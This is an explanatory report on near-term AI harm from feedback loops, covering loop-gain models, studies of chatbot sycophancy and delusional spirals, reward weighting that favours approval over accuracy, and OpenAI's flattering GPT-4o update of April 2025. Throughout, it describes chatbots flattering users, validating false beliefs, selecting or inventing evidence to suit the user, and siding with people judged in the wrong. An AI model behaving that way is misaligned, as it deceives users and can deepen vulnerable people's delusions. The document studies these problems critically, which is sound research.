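# Near-Term Harm from Human–AI Feedback Loops and Organisational Dynamics

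## Feedback loops, incentives and organisational strain: the basic ideas

Serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in the next few years could come from a leap in what AI can do, or from the way people and institutions interact with systems much like today's. Much of the writing on catastrophic AI risk concerns the leap. Near-term harm is harm from existing systems or their close successors, with no step change in capability. The term refers to the cause of the harm as well as its timing, so it excludes harm from a machine that became vastly more capable next spring, even if the damage occurred the same week.

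Some near-term harm is already happening. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting that May, reports that AI safety incidents affect millions of users. It is hard to judge from such a broad figure how severe the incidents were, but the scale is not surprising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, so a fault that affected one user in a thousand would affect about a million people.

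### Models, chatbots, agents and rewards

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it rather than writing its rules by hand. They give a large network of simple processing units an enormous body of writing and have it repeatedly predict what comes next. After a wrong prediction, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, and the predictions improve. The finished model contains no list of instructions that an engineer could read, which is one reason its behaviour is hard to foresee.

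A chatbot is a product that developers build around such a model. ChatGPT, for instance, joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. When the user sends a message, the software normally sends the model the earlier conversation too, so the user's previous messages and the chatbot's replies both shape the next reply.

An agent is an AI model that developers have set up to take actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a memory or control of a computer. An agent can delete a file or make an unwanted purchase by mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake is only text until somebody acts on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates agents as riskier because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

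After the first round of training, developers refine the model, in part through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different behaviours and those that earn a higher reward become more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. Most advice and conversation can't be checked this way, so developers ask people to mark the answers they prefer, and training makes answers of that kind more common. The reward therefore tracks what raters approve of, which is usually but not always what is true or good for them. This mismatch is one cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

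### Feedback loops and loop gain

A feedback loop is a chain of effects in which an output returns as an input. In a reinforcing loop the returning effect enlarges the original change, and in a balancing loop it shrinks it. The systems analyst Donella Meadows, in an essay on where to intervene in a system, gives everyday examples of both. Money in the bank earns interest, which puts more money in the bank. People with flu infect others, who go on to infect others again. A thermostat does the opposite: the room cools, the furnace comes on, and the cold that started the process goes away. (Engineers speak of "positive" and "negative" feedback, which has nothing to do with good and bad. Flu is a positive loop.)

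How far a loop carries a change depends on the loop gain, the fraction of a change that comes back after one pass round the loop. A simple model makes this exact:

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + d

Here x is the size of whatever is growing (such as a user's confidence in a false idea), t counts passes round the loop, g is the loop gain, and d is a constant push from outside on each pass. If g = 0.8, d = 1 and x starts at zero, then x is 1 after one pass, 1.8 after two and 2.44 after three. The steps get smaller because x loses a fifth of its size on each pass but gains only 1. It levels off where the loss equals the push. At that level x(t+1) equals x(t), so x = g·x + d, which gives x = d/(1−g) = 1/0.2 = 5. The loop therefore turns a constant push of 1 into a lasting effect of 5.

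With g = 1.05, no positive x satisfies that equation. Every pass returns more than went in, so x grows without limit. The table compares a few gains, all with d = 1 and x starting at zero. A negative gain represents a balancing loop.

| Loop gain g | x after 5 passes | x after 50 passes | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 18.5 | 20 |
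| 1.05 | 5.5 | 209 | none |

After five passes, gains of 0.95 and 1.05 produce similar values of x. After fifty, x has nearly levelled off with a gain of 0.95 but has passed 200 with a gain of 1.05. Anyone with only imperfect measurements of the early passes will struggle to tell which case they are in. Small differences in the gain also matter more the closer it is to 1. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples the final level.

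The same multiplier, 1/(1−g), is standard in climate science. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, derives it for the Earth's temperature (he calls g the "feedback factor" and keeps "gain" for the total multiplication) and corrects the common mistake of thinking that a reinforcing loop must run away. Warming puts more water vapour into the air, which adds to the warming, but the temperature still settles if g is below 1. If g is above 1, the equation has x rising for ever, which nothing real does. Roe explains that the equation has left out some other process that eventually takes over. That process may take over only after much harm has been done, as when an epidemic ends because too few people are left to infect.

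In real systems, gains also change over time. Meadows notes that people who hear of an epidemic take stronger steps to avoid infection. Each patient then infects fewer others. Similarly, the gain in a chatbot feedback loop may fall because users grow wary, a friend steps in, or a developer retrains the model. If g drops from 1.05 to 0.8 after the fiftieth pass, x falls from 209 to about 27 within ten passes and continues towards 5, although any damage done when x was 209 may remain. Gains can also rise, for example if a product update makes a chatbot more agreeable.

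The model counts passes, not days, so the gain alone does not show how long people have to react. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time taken by one pass round a loop the "generation time" and argues that analysts have neglected it. He is writing about AI that improves AI, but the point applies to other loops too. Fifty passes might take an afternoon in a conversation, or decades if every pass needs a new generation of models. Timing also matters for balancing loops, because a late correction can overshoot or arrive after the harm. Meadows once used a hotel shower in London whose water took at least a minute to respond to the tap, and the temperature swung from hot to cold and back.

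Nobody has measured g for most of the loops that matter here, so the formula serves as a guide to reasoning. The closest to a measurement is *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which fitted a statistical model to the chat logs of nineteen people who had shown delusional thinking. It estimated how strongly each delusional message influenced later ones and how quickly that influence faded. The effects build up if new delusional messages arrive before the influence of earlier ones has faded; otherwise, the conversation tends to calm down. These estimates are not values of g, and they come from a group selected because something had gone wrong, but they show that researchers can study such a loop with data.

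### Three sources of near-term harm

Near-term harm can come from feedback loops between people and models, from incentives, and from organisational strain. The three often occur together, but they are worth separating because they need different remedies.

People and models form a feedback loop when each side's output becomes the other's input. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), an article on chatbots and mental illness, describes such a loop within a single conversation. The chatbot reinforces a user's belief, the user restates it with more conviction, and that statement becomes part of the text the chatbot uses to produce its next reply. A slower loop runs through training, when people's ratings of one model shape the next. Either loop can cause harm without anyone intending it and without the model gaining any new ability.

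Incentives do damage when choices that make sense for each person or company together produce a bad result for everyone. In the textbook case of fishing, Meadows observes, scarcity raises the price of fish, so catching the remaining ones pays better. Software has a milder form of the problem. According to the essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a security bug costs the developer nothing until somebody exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost, while new features bring in money directly. Similar incentives can discourage frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, from sharing information. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want these companies to track how much of their own AI research AI now does. They expect a company to hesitate to build or share such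 measures alone, because of competition and because the numbers might attract regulators or bad publicity. Each company therefore has a reason to wait, even though all of them might be safer if they all reported.

An incentive of this sort does not have to involve a feedback loop. A company that skips a test to meet a deadline may cause harm once, without the effects feeding back into its later behaviour.

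Organisational strain is a state in which workload or pace exceeds what an organisation's people and procedures can handle reliably. Suppose a team can properly read 50 incident reports a week. If 60 arrive each week, the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 260 after half a year, even though nobody on the team has become careless or less skilled. Meadows makes the general point that a balancing loop has to grow with the load it corrects. Her example is a thermostat, which works well on a cold day but fails if someone opens all the windows. She also warns against stripping out emergency mechanisms because they look expensive and are seldom used, since removing them seems harmless until an emergency occurs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related pressure in AI, where the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management and makes it harder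 for institutions to build the capacity to govern.

Each source of harm can worsen another. Competition can create strain, because a developer that brings forward a launch date gives its reviewers less time for the same work. Strain can allow a harmful feedback loop to continue, because overworked staff may not read the complaints that would have prompted a correction. A loop can strengthen the incentive to please users, because those who enjoy agreement may come back more often, and a company that offers them less of it risks losing them.

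When feedback loops act on the same quantity, their gains add, but the factor by which they multiply a change grows much faster than the sum of the gains. In an example from Roe, one feedback alone multiplies a change by 1.5 and another alone multiplies it by 2. Their gains are 1/3 and 1/2, which sum to 5/6, so together they multiply the change by 6. Two loops with a gain of 0.6 each have a limited effect alone, but together they make a change grow without limit. A flattering chatbot and an online group that cheers the user on could therefore have a large combined effect, even if the effect of each alone is mild.

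### Sudden capability gains

A sudden capability gain is a large increase in what AI can do that happens quickly relative to the time people need to notice and respond. Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments would be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and they recommend tracking several indicators in real time. Ord worries that if each new model is far ahead of the previous one, society will lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of AI of intermediate power.

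To explain how such a gain could happen, researchers most often propose a reinforcing loop in which AI helps with AI research, which produces better AI, which helps more. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled this loop with computing power and human labour held fixed, and calibrated the model to recent progress. Across many simulated runs with different plausible parameters, 49% produced self-sustaining acceleration. The largest source of uncertainty was how quickly AI gets more research done per unit of computing. A result so close to even is not a good reason to dismiss a sudden gain or to assume one. Self-sustaining acceleration could also begin slowly enough for people to keep up, so it would not necessarily be sudden.

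Both accounts involve feedback loops. In the sudden-gain account the loop increases capability, whereas in the near-term account false beliefs, unchecked reliance or haste can build up while capability stays level. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a similar contrast at the scale of civilisation. It distinguishes decisive risk, where one abrupt event causes catastrophe, from accumulative risk, where catastrophe results from many smaller harms that wear down society's ability to recover.

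Both accounts can be true, of different harms or of the same one. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* treats the possible disasters as overlapping and guesses that, if the arrival of human-level AI does end badly, a combination of factors will be to blame rather than a single incident. This is weak evidence about near-term harm, because it is one person's guess about systems well beyond today's. A firmer reason is that a gain is sudden only relative to response time, so slow institutions can make a gain sudden. If a model's abilities rise sharply over three months, a developer that tests every week can watch it happen, while one whose reviewers are four months behind learns of it after the rise is over.

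## How a chatbot and its user strengthen each other's false beliefs

The shortest feedback loop between people and models occurs within a single conversation. When this loop involves a false belief, it can lead to a delusional spiral, a series of conversations in which the belief grows stronger with the chatbot's support.

### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that two colleagues stopped talking when he walked into the office kitchen, and that he wonders whether they are plotting to get him dismissed. The chatbot replies that he is right to trust his instincts and that a sudden silence often means people have something to hide. The man had thought a plot about 10% likely, but now thinks it somewhat more likely because an articulate and apparently neutral adviser has agreed with him. In his next message he asks what the plotters will do next, rather than whether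 there is a plot. The chatbot generates its reply by continuing the text of the conversation, which now includes his firmer wording and its earlier agreement, so the most likely reply takes the plot for granted.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, makes his mistake easy to see:

new odds = old odds × P(agreement if there is a plot) / P(agreement if there is no plot)

A 10% belief has odds of 1:9. If the man assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him when he is right as when he is wrong, each agreement doubles the odds. Six agreements multiply them by 64, to 64:9, which is a probability of 64/73, or about 88%. His reasoning is correct, but his assumption about how the chatbot produces its replies is wrong. A chatbot that always agrees is just as likely to agree when there is no plot as when there is one, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1:9 however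 many times it agrees.

Researchers can easily test how a user's wording affects the model, because no human user has to take part. *Technological folie à deux* includes 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an employee with a set level of paranoia, and another copy played the chatbot. Paranoia in either copy's messages increased paranoia in the other's. These simulations are useful evidence about the model, but they are poor evidence about worried employees because a model played the employee.

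### Why a perfect reasoner can still spiral

It might seem that only a careless or vulnerable person would go on making the man's mistake. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested that idea by simulating a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. She wants to settle a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, and she starts out at 50%. Every round of conversation has four steps:

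1. The user states an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one piece. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing or inventing whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it honestly.
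4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the bot is always honest.

The bot has no built-in preference for either conclusion. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π, from 0 (honest) to 1 (completely sycophantic), and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. With these settings, each item that points to danger multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), so a user reaches 99% confidence after seeing twelve more items that point to danger than to safety. With an honest bot, this happens by chance in fewer than 1% of conversations. With a completely sycophantic bot that can invent evidence, it happens in about half, because the user's first opinion is equally likely to be true or false and the replies then reinforce it. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an honest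 bot. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimated sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% for leading models.

They also simulated a bot that invented evidence at random, whatever the user had said. It also caused spirals, but fewer at every level of π above zero. The effect therefore comes partly from the false statements and partly from the way the replies follow the user's opinion.

Stopping the bot from inventing things helps only partly. When Chandra and colleagues tried a bot that reports only true evidence but picks whichever item suits the user, spirals became less common but still increased with π. In the model, a randomly chosen true item supports the false view 40% of the time, but a bot choosing between two items has a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) of finding at least one that does. If the bot always picks the item that suits the user, there is a tipping point at about 71% confidence in the falsehood,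 beyond which more than half the messages she receives favour it, even though all of them are true. Receiving just three more items for the falsehood than against it raises her confidence in it from 50% to 77%. Similarly, somebody who mostly sees accurate headlines about severe allergic reactions will get the wrong idea about vaccines.

Warning the user makes spirals much rarer in the simulation. The "informed" user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but not how often it does so (π), and she estimates the bot's sycophancy and the truth about vaccines together. She still spirals more often than with an honest bot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, because the bot is informative often enough to be worth heeding. Above that range, the bot flatters her so constantly that she notices and stops listening. Even with both the warning and a bot that states only truths, spirals remain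 slightly more common than with an honest bot from π = 0.2 upwards. The truthful bot misleads an informed user more often than one that makes things up, probably because selected truths leave fewer signs of bias than fabrications.

Because the informed user has an accurate picture of the bot, the rules of probability limit how often she can still go badly wrong. She can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that a small rate still means many people when a billion use chatbots. That is fair, but the result for informed users is much less alarming than the paper's title.

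The simulated user also has nobody else to ask, which is untrue of most people but perhaps roughly true of someone who has withdrawn from friends and family. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) presents a related model in which outside evidence can enter. The user's belief drifts back to its usual level if left alone, but the chatbot's feedback works against that drift. The strength of the feedback is the bot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's susceptibility to flattery, so halving either factor halves it. In the simplest version, the belief returns to neutral if the feedback strength is below a threshold. Above the threshold, even a slight initial leaning grows into a firm belief at one extreme and stays there, though strong enough genuine evidence can still reverse it. This is similar to how x grows when the loop gain exceeds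 1, except that here the growth levels off. Neither team fitted its model to data from real users, so the threshold for an actual person is unknown.

### Testing the mechanism on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, began with a similar theoretical argument. They prove that if a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis instead of from the world, a group of ideal reasoners gets no closer to the truth on average, while each member becomes more confident in their initial hypothesis.

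Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a classic puzzle. Their 557 participants had to discover a rule governing sets of three numbers, and all of them first saw 2-4-6. The rule was only that every number is even, but people who see 2-4-6 are likely to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another set. A set such as 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the rule, so it feels like confirmation even though it can't reveal that the guess is wrong. The set 2-8-14 can, because it fits the rule but not the guess. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sets.

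| How the chatbot chose number sets | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets obeying the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction on choosing sets | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Participants did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot, which had no instruction to please anyone, as with the one told to confirm every guess. The gap in confidence was 0.87 standard deviations (Cohen's d) between the ordinary chatbot and the contradicting one, and 1.92 between the ordinary chatbot and random sets. Researchers usually call 0.8 large. In a fifth group, where the chatbot flattered participants warmly but had no instruction about which sets to show, 11.8% found the rule, so the flattering tone does not seem to have caused the poor results.

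The results for discovery are less clear than those for confidence. Batista and Griffiths predicted that confirming sets would produce fewer discoveries than contradicting ones. They did (8.4% against 14.1%), but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The most striking comparison, between random sets and the ordinary chatbot, was exploratory. More people also dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating. The typical participant spent five minutes on a puzzle that people are unlikely to have strong feelings about.

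### Quarrels, dependence and everyday decisions

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether agreeable chatbot replies change how people treat each other. They first measured how agreeable chatbots are, and found that across eleven models, replies endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from an online forum where members judge each other's quarrels, using only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

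Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past for eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. On a seven-point scale, those who had the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship than the other group did. They also trusted their chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Participants who read a sycophantic reply about an imagined quarrel shifted further. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human made no significant difference to either effect.

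An exploratory analysis in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests how this happens. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. In this way they resemble the truthful but selective bot in the simulations, which misleads by leaving things out. However, the experiments measured people's intentions straight after a chat, not whether they later apologised.

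Dependence takes longer to develop. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a three-week study in which 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. By the end, the sycophantic group was almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Both effects were small (d of about 0.2). The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not change. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

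Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. With 1,099 participants, they found neither effect. This is in tension with the results on repairing quarrels, though the studies measured different outcomes and used different comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, while in the imagined quarrels Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with replies that told people they were wrong. Some of the difference in the imagined quarrels may therefore come from criticism making people more conciliatory rather than flattery making them less so.

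The strongest evidence against a general spiral comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave about 1,500 people decisions taken from economics research, such as how much to invest, how much money to share with a stranger, and what earnings to forecast for a company. Each participant did ten of thirty tasks and said beforehand which way they were leaning. On some tasks, picked at random, they then talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding, and on the rest they decided without one. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet after the chats, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat, whereas an amplifying chatbot should have moved them further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to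 predict the result, and 82% expected the chats to move people further apart.

Sycophancy still had an effect, since the two sides converged less when Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be even more supportive. But they did not end up further apart than they did with no chat. The likely explanation is that users learned from the chatbot, which supplied facts and some opposing arguments. Users also seem to have allowed for its slant.

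That explanation also suggests that the result is less reassuring when the model has only the user's account to go on. A model has plenty of information about investing, but all it has about a conversation between two people in an office kitchen is what the user has typed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real-world chatbot use, found that when conversations risked distorting a user's view of reality, the most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, ahead of false precision about uncertain matters. In most of the groups of conversations examined, the problem grew as the conversation went on, typically with the user seeking out the distortion and building on it. An average over thirty economics tasks, each with a chat of at most four minutes, is weak evidence about long conversations of that kind.

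### Inside long delusional conversations

Mehta and colleagues studied the extreme cases, using logs from nineteen participants that contain 390,447 messages. Many of the delusions were about a chatbot becoming conscious or a grand scientific theory with mystical elements, and some conversations seem to have begun as role-play. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

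The table shows estimates of how much one delusional message raises the odds of another. They cover four pathways, because the user and the chatbot can each influence their own later messages and the other's. Initial strength is in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and half-life is the number of turns the influenced speaker takes before the influence halves. The last column converts the average accumulated influence into a multiplier on the odds.

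| Pathway | Initial strength | Half-life | Average effect on odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 turns | ×1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 turns | ×1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 turns | ×1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 turns | ×3.0 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded fast. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the stronger of the two. The largest average effect was that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. Once the chatbot has given a delusional reply, its later replies tend to stay consistent with it, even if the user says little to encourage them. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test both whether a model avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

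To check that the influence ran both ways, they refitted the model without the chatbot's effect on the user, and it matched the logs much less well. This shows that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, but not that they cause it. Several sleepless nights, for example, could make a user both write more strangely and draw stranger replies. The labels are also rough. Human raters judged, by majority, that about a third of the user messages the language model flagged as delusional were not.

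### Does the chatbot cause the illness?

The nineteen participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, or through media contacts. Such a sample would look much the same whether chatbots made healthy people delusional or people who were already becoming delusional spent long hours with chatbots. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison group of similar people who used no chatbot, or whose chatbot replied differently. Researchers cannot ethically create such a group by trying to induce delusions. It is also unclear how the comparison chatbot should reply, because Mehta and colleagues note that flatly contradicting a delusion often fails.

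A case in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell cause from effect. A 19-year-old man came to a clinic in a first episode of psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with shared reality. He believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks on medication he had improved little, and his parents reported that he now spent most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot may have kept the delusion going. Equally, he may have withdrawn from people because his treatment was not working, and found the chatbot easier company. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of such reports, concludes that no published case has established a causal link.

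The best clinical count so far comes from Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of a large American medical centre from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 28 patients whose notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. They classed the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases. In only three was it a catalyst, bringing on new symptoms in somebody previously healthy. (In six others the AI had become the subject of the delusion, and one case fitted no category.)

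Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. That is plausible, though staff may also take a fuller history from patients they are meeting for the first time.

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives OpenAI's own estimates of how common the problem is. The available percentages count different things, so they are not directly comparable.

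| Source | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active in a week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Messages with such signs | All messages | 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | ChatGPT users active in a week | 0.15% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose notes describe chatbot use worsening psychosis | 215,712 mental health patients at one centre | 0.013% |

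OpenAI's figures include people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people, but some people in any population that size will be psychotic or manic in a given week. OpenAI gives no matching rate for non-users. Rare conditions are also hard to count by machine. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would alone produce a rate of 0.05%, most of the reported figure. The hospital figure is probably too low, because it misses patients nobody asked about chatbots and people who never sought care. Neither figure measures the chance that using a chatbot will make a person psychotic.

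### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists and some psychiatrists call these cases "AI psychosis". It is not an established diagnosis, and Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that it should not become one, mainly because the term covers too much. Writers apply it to schizophrenia, mania, brief delusional episodes that pass within weeks, and even falling in love with a chatbot. These call for different treatment or none. Delusions about AI are also not necessarily a new kind of delusion, since people have long had delusions about the technology of their day. An account from 1810 describes a man who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was controlling him.

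They consider "AI-induced psychosis" no better, because it assumes that AI is the cause. They compare it to "job loss psychosis". They add that if chatbots could readily make healthy people psychotic, one would expect far more cases, given how many people use them. Labels can also do harm, because someone who fears being called psychotic may hide a worrying attachment to a chatbot from the friends or doctors best placed to help.

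These are good reasons to drop the label, but they do not show that chatbots are harmless. A feedback loop can worsen a condition that something else started, such as an illness, a drug or a bereavement. Many people hold odd beliefs without being ill, and Mehta and colleagues point out that a delusion becomes a clinical matter largely because of how firmly a person holds it, how much it preoccupies them and how much distress it causes. Hours of daily agreement from a chatbot could plausibly increase both conviction and preoccupation. Low case numbers do not rule this out, because a chatbot that deepens existing illness would add few new patients to the count while making some existing patients much sicker.

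Nielsen and Osler accept that the conversations themselves deserve study. Friends and relatives see the world from their own position, and their doubts and corrections help keep a person's sense of reality in line with everyone else's. A chatbot can feel like the same kind of company, but it adapts to whatever the user brings to the conversation. The user may then feel that they still share a reality with others while steadily losing touch with it, even if they hold no single belief that a doctor would call delusional.

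Clinicians can treat a patient without knowing whether AI use caused the illness. Bergson and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask psychiatric patients about their use of AI, and the answers could matter to patients' recovery even if their illness began before they used AI.

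## How people's approval and models' own output shape the next model

A model has already been trained by the time a user talks to it. Its readiness to agree comes partly from that training, which draws on people's opinions of earlier models and on what people have written. Both sources create feedback loops. One pass through a loop can take months, much longer than a conversation, but its effects can reach every user of the next model at once.

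### When the reward prefers flattery

The reward in reinforcement learning usually combines several signals. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says its signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal matters most when the signals disagree.

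Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to check a business plan that will lose money. An honest answer points out the problem, and a flattering one calls the plan strong. The developer computes the reward as

reward = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × approval

where w is the weight on accuracy. An automatic grader scores accuracy from 0 to 1. It gives the honest answer 0.8 but still gives the flattering one 0.6, because the flattering answer is fluent and gets many details right. Approval is the share of users who would click "thumbs up": 0.4 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. (All these numbers are invented.)

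| Weight on accuracy | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

When accuracy has 70% of the weight, more than twice as much as approval, the flattering answer still scores higher overall. This is because the grader rates the honest answer only 0.2 higher, while users rate the flattering one 0.5 higher. With a perfect grader, which would give the honest answer 1 and the flattering one 0, the honest answer would score higher as long as accuracy had more than a third of the weight. Approval is therefore most likely to distort training where accuracy is hard to check, as with advice about a business or a marriage, and least likely to do so in arithmetic.

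Approval can also influence which model a developer releases. The developer may train several versions and release the one that test users like best. This favours whatever pleases people, even if approval played no part in training.

When a model trained on approval pleases its users, they give more of the same approval, which shapes the next model. In the experiments on quarrels and dependence, people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more than a franker one, and a small majority chose to keep it after trying the alternatives. Users who dislike flattery may leave and stop rating answers. If 500 users want agreement and 500 want candour, and an agreeable update drives away a fifth of the second group, 56% of the remaining users want agreement. The next round of ratings will then favour agreement more, even though no one's preferences have changed.

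### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of approval distorting a model is GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had made five major updates to the model in less than a year. For each, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them.

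The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the step from 80% to 70% in the table, where a modest change in weights reverses which answer scores higher. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the sycophancy went away.

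Before release, the company's automatic tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). They report that staff had narrowed many candidates down to a handful, and that a version staff called HH stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

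OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Its safety tests focused on deliberate misuse and on high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

Staff also talked to each new model at length, in what they called "vibe checks", and some of these expert testers said the new version felt slightly off. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about the model's sycophancy. This matters because managers can overrule a vague concern more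 easily than a specific one. In both accounts, the company released the update because of the favourable user data, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested whether users approved of it. A flattering model passes such a test for the same reason it earned a high reward in training. The testers' judgement was valuable because it did not depend on users' approval.

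OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

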